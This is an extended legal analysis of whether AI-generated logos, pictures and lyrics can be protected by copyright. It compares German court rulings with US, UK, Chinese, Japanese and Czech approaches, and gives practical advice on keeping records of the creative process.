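The artist's last argument was the exception for pastiche, which allows a new creation to borrow from an existing work without consent if it enters into a recognisable artistic dialogue with it. She had not explained where her song did this, and a comparison of the two texts showed only that they matched.

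Schlinger (2026) reports in *OLG Frankfurt setzt sich in Urteil mit Pastiche-Schranke auseinander* that, according to the songwriter's law firm, the music undisputedly came from Suno and is not eligible for copyright. If so, she can stop others from using her words but has no copyright in the melody.

This approach is easier on authors than the Munich threshold. The Frankfurt court did not ask whether the human part dominated the finished song, in which an AI had made all the music. But the songwriter could point to a complete text that existed before the AI became involved, which gave her an advantage over the logo claimant, who could point only to his prompts.

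### What happens to the presumption of authorship?

Under section 10(1) of the German Copyright Act, a person named as the author in the usual way on copies of a published work is presumed to be its author until someone proves otherwise. The songwriter was credited when the song came out, so she might be able to rely on this rule.

The regional court held that the defendant had sufficiently substantiated the challenge to the presumption of authorship by submitting an expert report. The songwriter then had to explain in detail why the report's indications were wrong and how she had written the lyrics. If she had used AI for them, she would also have had to say which elements were her own.

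A report that convinced nobody could have this effect, even though the statute requires proof to the contrary, most likely because the presumption was made for a different kind of dispute. When two people both claim to have written a text, the presumption favours the one whose name is on it. But its wording assumes that there is a work, and a name on a streaming platform is weak evidence that a person rather than a machine wrote the words.

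According to Pfitzer, the appeal court went further and held that a text is no longer highly likely to be human-made if current technology could also have produced it. AI systems can now produce competent lyrics and logos in seconds, so this applies to almost any short text or simple picture made in the last few years. Pfitzer concludes that the presumption of authorship is starting to weaken for such content.

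The separate presumption that helped the "Paris Bar" painter has a firmer basis, because a hand-painted canvas, unlike typed lyrics, is itself evidence that a person made it.

The courts have used the rules of proof in three quite different situations:

| Case | Who relied on a human creation | What that person presented | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, logos | Claimant | Prompts for the logos | Not works, because the prompts left the design to the AI |
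| Düsseldorf, dog picture | Defendant | No explanation of prompts or choices | AI image not shown to be a work |
| Frankfurt, lyrics | Claimant | Raw version, affidavits, credit as lyricist | Raw version is a work |

### When must an author explain how a work arose?

The regional court required the songwriter to describe her creative process because the other side had presented concrete indications of AI use. Under that rule, a person who copies a text cannot make the author prove human authorship merely by claiming that AI wrote it.

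The appeal court did not decide whether such indications are necessary. It thought the expert report would have been enough if they were, so the songwriter had to explain herself either way.

If a copier can claim that AI made a work without giving any reasons, every songwriter or designer who sues may have to produce drafts, including people who have never used AI. Requiring indications of AI use protects them, but perhaps not by much. The court rejected nearly all of the Frankfurt report, yet the report was still enough to make the songwriter explain how she worked. Authors with older works have less to fear, because nobody can plausibly attribute a song from 1995 to an AI.

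### Why a detector score of 77 per cent failed

The report's author had found that the lyrics lacked a common thread and poetic devices, and that some sentences made little sense. He also ran the lyrics through an AI detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether an AI wrote a text. The detector attributed them to an AI "to 77 per cent".

The court refused to take the score literally because nothing in the report made the figure comprehensible. Read literally, the score would put the chance that the songwriter wrote the lyrics at 23 per cent. That seems low enough to defeat her claim, even though a party in preliminary injunction proceedings need only show that its case is more likely than not.

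That was right. The figure could be the program's confidence that AI wrote the lyrics, or the share of the text it flagged as suspicious. Even a confidence score is of little use unless the court knows how often the detector is wrong and how common AI-written lyrics are among the texts it might be used to check.

Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of AI-written lyrics and wrongly flags 20 per cent of human-written ones. If 30 out of 100 lyrics are AI-written, it flags 24 of these and 14 of the other 70, so 63 per cent of the flagged lyrics are AI-written. If only 10 out of 100 are AI-written, it flags 8 of these and 18 of the other 90. The share then drops to 31 per cent, so a flagged lyric is more likely to be human-written. These numbers are invented, and a court would need real ones to use a detector's score.

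It would also need to know which version the program examined. If the program examined the released version, the score might reflect Suno's changes rather than the draft the court relied on.

Even if the 77 per cent figure had been reliable, it would not have settled the case, because the songwriter had other evidence. The figure puts the odds that she wrote the lyrics at 23 to 77. Those odds rise above 50:50 if the other evidence is at least 3.4 times as likely to exist when she wrote the lyrics as when an AI did. A dated draft and two consistent accounts might well be that strong. German judges do not calculate in this way, but they must assess all the evidence together.

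The court's other arguments against the report are less convincing. It reasoned that an AI recognises and reuses familiar patterns, so an unusual structure without a recurring chorus suggests a human author. It also thought that an AI would be more likely to use poetic devices than to avoid them. This may describe what a chatbot writes when a user asks only for a song, but a current model will also write lyrics with no chorus and clumsy rhymes if asked.

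The regional court had read similar features differently. It accepted that inconsistencies and breaks in the lyrics were strong indications of AI use, but held that they could also be an expression of artistic freedom. The Decoder's *German court says "it's AI" isn't enough to void copyright* adds that the court thought this especially true of song lyrics. The expert took the text's weaknesses as signs of a machine, the regional court considered them ambiguous, and the appeal court thought some of them pointed to a human. Style is evidently a poor guide to who wrote a short text, and will become a worse one as AI systems imitate more styles.

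### What persuaded the Frankfurt judges

The appeal court relied mainly on affidavits from the songwriter and her producer, which it found coherent. An affidavit is a formal written statement, and knowingly making a false one to a German court is a crime. The credit on the published song had not settled the question of authorship, but it supported their account, as did her statement that she was also named as the lyricist with GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters.

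It made no difference that she had never published anything before, since a first work can be protected too.

This evidence had weaknesses. The producer was the songwriter's partner, and the information about GEMA came from her. Anyone who wanted to pass off an AI-written text as their own could also put their name on it. The account was believable, probably because its parts fitted together well, with a dated first version, a revision on the same day and a second person who had received the text.

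### Both cases were urgent proceedings

German courts can grant a preliminary injunction quickly because they examine the facts less thoroughly than in a full trial. The applicant has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and can use affidavits. In a full trial the judge must be convinced, and the producer would probably have to testify and answer questions.

The songwriter might therefore find it harder to prove her authorship in a full trial. Her success depended on facts that the court accepted based on written statements. Schlinger reports that her lawyer calls the October ruling final. However, a final decision on an injunction settles only the urgent proceedings, so the parties can still litigate the claim itself.

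The lower standard matters less for the Düsseldorf decision. The operator did not meet even that standard, because he offered no account that the court could have found credible. The judges could also compare the two images to see whether his picture took over the photograph's lighting or perspective.

The Munich claimant brought an ordinary lawsuit, so he had to meet the full standard of proof. But he lost because his prompts were not creative enough, so a lower standard would not have helped him.

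### Which records should an author keep?

Pfitzer advises authors to keep dated drafts, notes and intermediate versions. For pictures made with AI, D Young & Co recommends recording the prompts, the presettings and how the user selected among the outputs. Together with the three cases, this suggests keeping the following:

- **The version from before the AI was used.** A draft or sketch is the most valuable record, because a court may be able to protect it without deciding what the AI contributed.
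- **Every prompt with the output it produced, in order.** A prompt alone doesn't show whether the AI followed it.
- **The settings**, including the name and version of the system, any uploaded picture and, if the tool shows it, the seed.
- **Short notes on selections and corrections.** "Kept no. 4 because the bell forms the cuff" is more useful than a folder of forty pictures.
- **Files with manual changes**, ideally with their layers or edit history.

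It helps if someone else has a dated copy, because file dates are easy to change and an AI can now produce convincing drafts after the fact. An email to a client or producer is harder to fake, and its recipient can testify. It also helps if the author's name appears on the published work, which counted in Frankfurt but was not decisive.

People who never use AI have reason to keep drafts as well, because a copier may accuse them of using it.

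However, records help only if they show something creative. The Munich claimant had documented his prompts well, but the judge used them to show how much he had left to the AI. The dog-school operator kept quiet and also failed to establish that a protected work existed. A user who has typed only general requests gets no copyright by documenting them or by staying silent.

### Could a higher court settle the matter soon?

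Neither the Düsseldorf nor the Frankfurt injunction case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, because section 542(2) of the Code of Civil Procedure excludes appeals to it in such proceedings. That court could rule on the protection of AI output only if an ordinary lawsuit reached it through the lower courts. A judge at any level could also refer the question to the CJEU, though the Munich judge did not.

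The pending cases that Morgan Lewis described in June 2026 raise other questions. The Federal Court of Justice had scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026 in a photographer's case against LAION, a non-profit association that compiles datasets for AI training (I ZR 281/25). The case concerns whether LAION could lawfully download his picture without permission to compile a dataset. The Higher Regional Court Munich has an appeal pending in GEMA's lawsuit against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised (6 U 3662/25 e).

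The closest case at the CJEU is *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), because one of the Hungarian court's four questions concerns AI output. The court asks who is responsible if a chatbot's answer infringes a publisher's copyright. Morgan Lewis's list of issues in the case does not include whether the person who typed the prompt can own copyright in the answer.

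## How much human contribution would be enough?

Under the Munich test, a person's creative choices must be visible in the picture and dominate it. No particular number of prompts or edits is enough to meet that test. Someone who draws a logo and has an AI finish it has a good chance of meeting it, as does someone who substantially redraws an AI draft by hand. A very detailed prompt might also be enough, but legal scholars disagree, and neither the Munich nor the Düsseldorf court protected a picture because of its prompts.

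### The routes in paragraph 19

In paragraph 19 of its ruling, AG München accepted that a person can shape an AI-generated picture through individual settings, creative prompting or later changes to the result. Choosing from several results can also help, but only together with another contribution. The judge gave no detailed examples, so readers can only infer how each route would work in practice.

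Settings must be individual to the picture. Picking a square format or a preset called "flat design" is hardly enough, because many other users pick the same. Suppose instead that a designer sets up a procedure that allows only four colours, mirrors the left half of the logo on the right and keeps the rim of the bell on a curve she has defined. Like Richter with his cathedral window, she has determined part of the design before the computer starts. The features she chose would recur in every result, however much the rest varied. Copyright could cover those features as they appear in the finished logo, but anyone could use the same procedure to make a different one.

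According to TCI Law, the Federal Court of Justice's *Ad Blocker IV* decision of 31 July 2025 (I ZR 131/23) extended a program's copyright to code that the author had not written directly, but had produced by writing other code. This gives only limited support to the route through settings, because ordinary code determines what it generates, whereas an image generator fills in whatever the user leaves out.

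The best argument that prompting can be enough comes from Hugenholtz (2025), in *Copyright and the Expression Engine*. A study of AI and copyright that he co-wrote for the European Commission divides creative work into conception, execution and "redaction", which means selecting, editing and finishing. AI has largely taken over the execution, but the user still makes choices before and after it. Hugenholtz argues that the "creative distance" between the prompts and the picture gradually disappears as the user reacts to drafts with new prompts, selects and edits.

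The Munich judge would not accept that every new prompt reduces this distance. An instruction counts if it contains a creative choice, such as turning a cuff into the rim of the bell, and that choice appears in the next version. Comparing the versions before and after the instruction would show this, and copyright could then cover the resulting shape.

Later changes by hand are easier to prove, since comparing the files from before and after editing shows exactly what the person did. But the changes must also be creative. Removing a sixth finger is a repair, while redrawing the outline of the hands can be a design decision. Hugenholtz thinks choices at this last stage could make the entire production original, depending on the circumstances. If the changes affect only part of the picture, though, it is hard to see why copyright should cover more than that part.

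Selection adds nothing to the picture, so it can show only in the features it preserves. It helps a copyright claim most when it follows a plan. If the designer's procedure produces twenty logos and she keeps the one in which the bell's curve continues the line of a thumb, her choice completes a design she had already begun. Paragraph 19 mentions selection only alongside settings, but there is no obvious reason it should not also support a claim based on specific prompts or manual changes.

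Someone who arranges several AI pictures creatively may have copyright in the arrangement, but cannot stop anyone from copying a single picture. Wolters Kluwer gives the example of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, where the US Copyright Office recognized copyright in the author's arrangement of images and text but not in the individual AI images.

### One logo in four versions

Suppose four people each use AI to make a logo that combines a handshake with a bell. No court has decided these cases. The assessments below apply the Munich test and assume that each finished logo would be protected by copyright if a person had drawn all of it.

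| How the person made the logo | Would it pass? | What copyright would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A prompt that only names the handshake and the bell | No | Nothing |
| 2. A prompt that fixes composition, line, proportions and colours | Doubtful | At most the design that the prompt determined |
| 3. The person's own drawing, fed in and still recognisable in the output | Probably; the safest version | The drawing, and whatever creative elements of it survive in the output |
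| 4. An AI draft that the person substantially redrew by hand | Probably | The redrawn elements and their arrangement |

Version 1 contributes even less than the claimant's opening prompt, which at least asked the AI to intermix the two shapes.

In version 2, the prompt might specify that the knuckles of the clasped hands form the dome of the bell and the two cuffs flare out as its rim. It could also specify that everything is drawn in a single unbroken navy line of even thickness, and that the clapper is pale yellow and takes up a fifth of the height. These are free choices, and together they may well be creative. But the AI might not follow some of them. If it draws an ordinary handshake under an ordinary bell, even an imaginative prompt has failed to shape the logo.

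If the output follows the prompt, a judge must still decide whether the user's choices dominate. The AI determined how the fingers bend and how the line gets from one hand to the other. A flat logo has fewer such details than a painting, which helps the user's case. A judge could reasonably decide either way. Running the prompt with several seeds would provide useful evidence, because if each output forms the bell differently, the user supplied only the idea of making a bell out of hands.

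Version 3 is the safest because the drawing can be a work before the AI is involved. Even if a court decided that the output as a whole is not the user's creation, anyone who copied the output would also copy the protected elements of the drawing that appear in it. The Higher Regional Court Frankfurt similarly protected the songwriter's lyrics through her draft. TCI Law thinks that an AI image based on the user's own copyrighted photo should be eligible for protection "without further ado". The US Copyright Office also accepts original elements from "human-authored expressive inputs", according to *(Hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026).

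TCI Law makes it sound a little too easy. The Düsseldorf case shows that an AI can take a protected photograph and keep only its motif. If the output contains a handshake and a bell but none of the user's lines or proportions, version 3 is no better than version 1. The user's drawing also needs enough form of its own. Two stick hands and an arrow labelled "bell" only tell the AI what to draw, as a written prompt would. In an American case about building plans, a court held that a client's thumbnail sketch did not make the client a joint author of the final drawings.

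Version 4 is almost as strong. The "Paris Bar" painter also started from an existing picture and became a co-author through his own design decisions. A logo offers fewer opportunities for such decisions, and somebody who only traces the AI's outlines to get a cleaner file has created nothing new. The word "substantially" therefore has to refer to changes in the design, not the hours spent on it. The user must also be able to show the AI draft, since otherwise nobody can tell what changed. Competitors may still copy whatever remains of that draft in the final logo.

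### How much of a mixed picture is protected?

Unlike the Munich threshold, the CJEU's approach allows copyright in only part of a logo. If the user of version 4 redrew only the bell, a competitor could use the AI-generated hands without the bell.

Hugenholtz would also have protection grow stronger with the human contribution. If a user wrote a few prompts and selected from the results, copyright might cover only identical or very similar pictures. For more intricate productions, it would also cover looser imitations, as it does for traditional works. He compares the weakest cases to Marcel Duchamp's "ready-mades", ordinary objects such as a urinal that the artist presented as art. He says copyright in these can only be "thin", protecting only against reproduction.

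The claimant in the Munich case could have won with thin protection, which covers little more than exact copying, because the defendant copied the logos unchanged. Hugenholtz would grant such protection even to someone whose only part in executing the picture was choosing from a handful of drafts, at least in art that is rich in ideas. But he makes this argument about art, where an idea can be expressed in endless ways, and not about logos.

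His proposal also has to fit with *Cofemel*, under which the extent of protection does not depend on how much creative freedom the author had. A court could not give a logo half the usual protection because an AI helped make it, but it could reach a similar result by asking what the copier took. On this view, copying infringes only if it takes the user's creative elements. If the user contributed only one, an imitation that leaves it out is lawful because it copies nothing the user created, even though the copyright itself is no weaker.

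In the United States, applicants for copyright registration must disclaim AI-generated material that is more than trivial, so they have to separate it from their own contribution in advance. Hugenholtz calls this "retrograde". He argues that the human contribution can run through the whole picture, and that nobody asks photographers to disclaim what the camera generated. German authors need to separate the two only if there is a dispute.

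### The registration of "A Single Piece of American Cheese"

On 30 January 2025 the US Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture made entirely of AI-generated material. It shows a face made of coloured glass with a third eye, spaghetti-like hair and a slice of melting cheese on its head. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, made the picture on the company's platform.

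He began with a short prompt that asked for fractured glass, "faces in the facets" and noodle hair. The model produced three images and he chose one. He then enlarged it and used inpainting, in which the user marks an area and has the AI regenerate only that part. Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) quotes the company as saying he did this "more than 35 times" within ten minutes. Some edits refined what was there, while others added the third eye, the cheese, an upper body and internal organs. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports roughly 35 AI edits. Some reports mention 35 elements instead, which is probably less accurate because several edits could affect the same element.

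The Office at first refused the application for lack of human authorship, but granted registration after the company sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video of the editing. According to Winshel (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, the Office found enough human authorship in the "selection, arrangement, and coordination" of the AI-generated material. The company had compared the picture to a collage.

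The registration covers only the way the cheese, the third eye and the other elements fit together. Invoke (2025) confirms that it did not claim the individual parts the AI had generated, so it has no copyright in the slice of cheese.

The case is useful evidence of how little human contribution can be enough, because Invoke wanted to find the minimum that the Office would accept. Patry calls the changes slight, and Winshel concludes that the threshold is not high. But Invoke sells the tool, so it had good reason to present the registration as a breakthrough. The registration is also an administrative decision, and Winshel notes that only an infringement case will show what such a right is worth.

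The result might have been different in Munich, where the user's choices would have had to dominate the picture. Keirsey decided where new elements went and chose among the AI's suggestions for each, but the AI drew all of them and the face underneath. The picture would have a better chance under *Mio/konektra*, which allows a creative arrangement of known shapes to be original. Either way, Keirsey had a stronger case than the owner of the handshake logo, because he built a composition piece by piece, while the quoted Munich prompts mostly adjusted one the AI had provided.

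The ten minutes would not have counted against him in Germany, where effort neither helps nor hurts a copyright claim. A judge in Genoa seems to have given time some weight in November 2026, when refusing an injunction over AI-generated meme characters. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that the court noted the ChatGPT session behind one of the characters had taken "only 15 minutes".

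### Can a prompt ever be detailed enough?

Keirsey could point to the places he had marked in the picture, whereas a user who writes one extremely detailed prompt and accepts the result unchanged can point only to the prompt.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the case against such users. The Office is defending its refusal to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a prize-winning picture that Jason Allen made with Midjourney, using at least 624 prompts, and then edited. The Office argues that a written description of a complex image "will inevitably fail to describe important elements", and that Midjourney fills the gaps at random. The same prompt therefore produces pictures with quite different expression, so in its view the user has supplied an idea and the machine has expressed it.

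Its examples include the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A longer prompt described an elderly woman as a hologram inside a *Star Trek* spaceship, but the picture showed a woman who was not elderly in a generic science fiction setting. The Office was also not persuaded by the number of Allen's prompts, because nothing indicated that the first 623 had influenced how Midjourney processed the last.

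Hugenholtz traces this position to two American articles from 2019. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo argued that users are not authors if they do not influence how the machine turns their contribution into the final work. Daniel Gervais argued that a machine's autonomous and unpredictable choices do not produce the originality that copyright requires.

Hugenholtz, by contrast, considers Allen's picture a work because it resulted from hundreds of prompts, countless drafts and extensive editing. He draws on a distinction that the German jurist Josef Kohler made in 1880 between a work's outer form and its inner form, the structure of its interwoven ideas. Copyright covers both, which is why copying a novel's detailed plot can infringe even if every sentence is new. Hugenholtz suggests that a series of prompts can create the inner form while the AI supplies the outer one.

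For the logo in version 2, the inner form would be the way hands, cuffs and clapper make up a bell, which seems a fair description of what its author contributed. But a logo has much less structure than a novel, so there is little between the bare idea and the visible lines. Hugenholtz concedes that idea and expression are harder to separate in pictures than in writing.

The law professor Edward Lee points out in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on "selection, coordination, and arrangement"* (2025) that inpainting also works through prompts, so the Office cannot sensibly accept it while rejecting "prompts alone". He would ask only whether the user has made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. He is right that copyright should not depend on the method, but marking an area gives the user control over placement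 that many text prompts do not. Danny Friedmann objects that the Office applies a much looser standard to works that people make themselves.

The Office's evidence does not justify the word "inevitably". A prompt with three words about an owl cannot show what a prompt with three hundred would achieve, and the examples come from a system whose instructions advised users to keep prompts short. The Office also did not consider newer models from early 2025 that can edit a picture in response to plain English. In its general report of January 2025, the Office was more careful and said only that detailed prompts do not control the output "at present", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025).

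Nor does a prompt have to determine everything, since the Office itself says that randomness is no bar to registration.

Text can completely determine a simple picture. Many logos are stored as SVG files, which are text files that list shapes with their coordinates and colours. If a user worked out such a list and an AI only converted it into an image, the user would have designed the logo, just as if they had drawn it. Real prompts lie somewhere between that list and a request for something "modern, minimal". The user becomes the author at some point between the two, which Wolters Kluwer places roughly where a chain of prompts forces a specific form on the output and pre-empts the AI's choices.

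The Munich judge did not rule this out, since paragraph 22 rejects only general and open-ended instructions. But a user's instructions would have to be very close to the SVG end of the range for the user to be confident of dominating the output. Anyone who can describe a logo that precisely could probably also sketch it, which would produce version 3.

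## Do other countries draw the line in the same place?

Most foreign authorities that have dealt with AI output agree with the Munich Local Court that copyright needs a human author, but they disagree about whether writing prompts can make someone an author. The US Copyright Office thinks that prompts alone cannot do so with current technology, while a court in Beijing has protected a picture because of the prompts and settings used to make it. The Munich court's position falls between these two. A 1988 UK law protects some works that have no human author.

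These differences can matter to the owner of a German logo, because a picture's copyright protection generally depends on the law of the country where someone uses it. A logo that has no copyright in Germany could in principle be protected in the UK or China.

### Can a machine be the author?

The best-known attempt to get copyright for a machine's work failed in the United States. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the machine as the picture's author and himself as its owner, and stated that the machine had created it autonomously. The Copyright Office refused. A federal court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in 2023, and the appeal court did the same on 18 March 2025.

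In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) based the appeal ruling on the US Copyright Act as a whole, because the Act does not define "author". An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, the author's family can inherit certain rights, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. None of this makes sense for a machine, and wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

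Millett added that none of these points is decisive on its own. In the nineteenth century, for example, married women could be authors even though the law barred them from owning their copyrights.

Thaler replied that US law already accepts companies as authors. Under the Act, an employer is "considered the author" of anything an employee creates as part of the job. The court read "considered" to mean that the employer takes over a human being's authorship, so there must first be a human author. The argument would not work in Germany either, because an employer there can only acquire rights to use the work.

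On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeal ruling therefore stands, but the refusal does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with it.

Other countries have reached the same answer with less litigation. Under official South Korean guidance from 2023, only a natural person can be an author, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's January 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*. EU governments took the same view in 2024 when they answered a Council of the EU questionnaire on AI and copyright.

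### Why the Thaler case did not decide the Munich question

Thaler told the Copyright Office that no human had made a creative contribution to his picture, but the claimant in Munich said that he was the author and had used the AI as a tool. The American ruling therefore does not show how the logo case should have been decided.

Thaler later tried a similar argument. In the district court he claimed for the first time that he had instructed and directed the AI, and on appeal he argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The appeal court refused to consider this because he had not raised it before the Copyright Office and had not properly challenged the lower court's finding on that point.

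Millett also said that requiring a human author does not rule out copyright in works people make with AI's help. The author can be the person who "created, operated, or used" the system. She left the question of how much the AI may contribute for another case. Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, kept the dispute just as narrow in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case. His question covered only works without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" by a person, so even a full Supreme Court judgment might not have addressed prompts.

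The court also left open whether Congress could change the rule. The Copyright Office had argued that the US Constitution itself requires human authors, but the judges did not need to rule on that argument because the Act already requires human authorship.

### The British exception

The UK Parliament drew the line differently long before generative AI. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated works that have no human author. The law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work as its author. Protection lasts 50 years from the making of the work, whereas ordinary copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death.

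This rule might have helped the claimant most with the laptop logo, his weakest claim in Munich, because it does not require a creative contribution from the person who benefits. But it is unclear who makes the necessary arrangements for an AI picture. It could be the user who types the prompt or the company that trained the model and runs it.

To be protected in the UK, an artistic work must also be original. English courts still follow the CJEU in asking whether the work expresses its author's free and creative choices, and it is hard to see how a picture without an author could meet that test.

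The UK Intellectual Property Office asked the public about section 9(3) in 2021. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the UK office found no case law applying the rule to AI, could not tell whether abolishing it would help or harm innovation, and left it in place. The government raised the subject again in a consultation that opened on 17 December 2024, but section 9(3) applies unless Parliament repeals it.

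Hong Kong, India and New Zealand have similar provisions, and how these apply to generative AI is equally uncertain. In 2020 India's Copyright Office registered a picture, *Suryast*, with an AI tool as co-author, but did not cite the provision. A year later it issued a notice withdrawing the registration. The picture is now the subject of a lawsuit in the United States.

### Are prompts enough in the United States?

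The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output, at least with the technology then generally available. Like the Munich judge, it compared the user to someone who commissions a work. It relied on two American cases about people who had others carry out their ideas.

In one case, an organisation had commissioned a sculpture from an artist. An appeal court explained that even detailed suggestions and directions did not make the organisation a joint author. In another, a man had a printer rescale and print a collection of maps to his exact instructions. The man was the author because the printer only had to transcribe what he wanted. So a person who gives instructions can be an author if carrying them out is a mechanical task. The Higher Regional Court Munich drew much the same line in the "Paris Bar" case when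 it distinguished authors from assistants.

To show that an image generator does more than transcribe a prompt, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture left out the highly detailed wood mentioned in the prompt, and the cat held the newspaper with a human hand. As with the owl-shaped jugs, the same prompt could produce a very different picture.

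The Munich judge would presumably have rejected the cat too, but the two authorities disagree about users who keep revising their prompts. The Office compared each revised prompt to another roll of the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control. AG München accepted that a person's influence can build up over successive prompts. AG München's view is better for tools that edit an existing picture. When someone has an AI darken one hand in a logo and leave the rest alone, the whole picture is not left to chance again. Even if the user controlled the change, it may still be too banal to meet copyright's creativity requirement.

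The Office also rejected a comparison with Jackson Pollock, who dripped and splashed paint onto his canvases and could not determine where every drop landed. Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the texture, and used his own body to apply the paint. The Office considers how much a person controls the making of the picture, not whether they can predict the result. This reasoning also answers the broad version of the Munich defendant's "black box" argument.

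The report notes that some systems rewrite the user's prompt before they generate anything, which the published Munich judgment does not address. ChatGPT, for example, automatically wrote longer, more detailed prompts for the image model DALL·E 3. A feature that appears to come from the user may therefore come from wording the user never wrote. Outsiders cannot know whether this happened with the Munich logos, because the judgment does not name the tool.

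A prompt can also be a copyrighted work itself if its text is creative enough. The claimant's 1,700-character prompt might qualify, but copyright in the text would not extend to the picture.

### The case that could test the American rule

The Office's report does not bind the courts, which interpret the Copyright Act for themselves. The first real test is likely to be *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the lawsuit over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, the picture for which Jason Allen wrote more than 600 prompts.

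Allen applied to register a version of his Midjourney picture that he had revised with Photoshop and with software that enlarges images, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that the Office says it could have registered his Photoshop changes if he had disclaimed the AI-generated parts, which he refused to do. The main question in the case is therefore whether his prompts give him rights in the AI-generated parts.

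Allen accuses the Office of a double standard. He argues that photographers get copyright even when the camera produces something unexpected, while AI users have to show precise control over what the viewer sees. Jenkins made a similar complaint about the Munich ruling, though hers was mainly about evidence. Allen's complaint is stronger because the Office treats the choices he made through prompts as ideas, however many there were, so proving that he made them isn't enough.

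Both sides had submitted their arguments by early 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as open on 7 July, and no ruling has turned up since. Even if Allen wins, he might not get a copyright, because he is challenging an administrative decision and the court could simply tell the Office to reconsider the facts of his application.

### Why did a Beijing court protect a prompted picture?

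Unlike the Munich court, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image, in a ruling of 27 November 2023. A man named Li had made a portrait of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a blogger named Liu used it to illustrate a poem. The court accepted that an author must be human, and held that Li was the author. In its view, his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments made the picture an intellectual achievement with a personal expression.

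The 150 prompts were mostly keywords and short phrases, not rounds of revision, and many of them told the model what to leave out. Li's adjustments are the more persuasive part of the case. He set technical parameters, including the seed, then changed some of them and added new terms to alter the result. Someone who changes a few settings and keeps the others can learn what each one does. The instructions quoted in the Munich judgment don't show this method.

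The AI still determined what the woman's face looked like and how the light fell on it. The Beijing court did not require Li's choices to outweigh the model's contribution, and he might well have lost under the Munich threshold.

Chinese courts have since decided cases both ways, and the Supreme People's Court has not settled the matter, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in a comment on the Munich ruling. Two cases from neighbouring cities in Jiangsu province, which became public in 2025, show what can affect the outcome.

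In Changshu, a man made a picture of a heart on the water by revising his prompts in Midjourney and then editing the result in Photoshop. He could show the court how the picture had developed, and the court protected it. In Zhangjiagang, a designer used Midjourney to make pictures of children's chairs shaped like butterflies, and sued a company over similar chairs. The designer had no original records of the process and could not reproduce the pictures, and the court did not find a sufficient creative contribution.

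The results differ, but the law behind them may be the same. Both courts looked for a person's creative choices, and only one claimant could show any. The failure to reproduce the pictures should not count for much by itself, because chance affects the picture even when the user guides the process carefully. The missing records are a better reason to rule against the designer, who was in much the same position as the dog-school operator in Düsseldorf without them. The Munich claimant had good records, but the instructions in them were not creative enough.

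Japan's official guidelines of May 2024 also allow for protection through prompts. Under them, courts and users should consider the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among several outputs, and any later changes by a person. The number of attempts makes sense as a factor only if each new attempt responds to the last one with a creative instruction. In that case the Munich judge would consider it too, so the factor is less generous than it sounds, even though the Munich ruling gives no weight to time and diligence.

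### A Czech case much like the one in Munich

The closest European parallel to the logo dispute is a case from Prague. A man asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, with only their hands visible. He put the picture on his website, a law firm copied it onto its own, and he sued the firm.

The Prague Municipal Court dismissed his claim in October 2023. (The U.S. Copyright Office dates the ruling to 2024, the year of the two commentaries it cites.) His only evidence that the prompt was his was his own statement. The court added that the AI could not be an author and that the prompt supplied at most the picture's theme. Taylor Wessing summarises the ruling as denying copyright to images that AI generates from a general prompt.

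The Prague prompt would have failed in Munich as well, since it describes a subject and a setting but hardly any visual form. Its most creative element is the choice to show only the hands, but close-ups of hands signing a contract are standard in business advertising. The case is therefore weak evidence of how courts would treat longer prompts, and it was also partly about missing proof.

### What can a person add to AI output?

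The United States is more generous once a person has contributed something other than a prompt. By January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, but each registration covered only what a human author had contributed.

On 21 February 2023, the US Copyright Office decided that copyright in Kris Kashtanova's comic *Zarya of the Dawn* covers the arrangement but not the AI-generated parts. Two years later, it used the same reasoning to reach the same result for *A Single Piece of American Cheese*.

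The owner of the handshake logo would have gained little from this route. According to its manual for examiners, the Office generally does not register a compilation of only two or three elements, because there is too little to select. His logo consists of a handshake and a bell, whereas a comic has dozens of pictures and captions to arrange.

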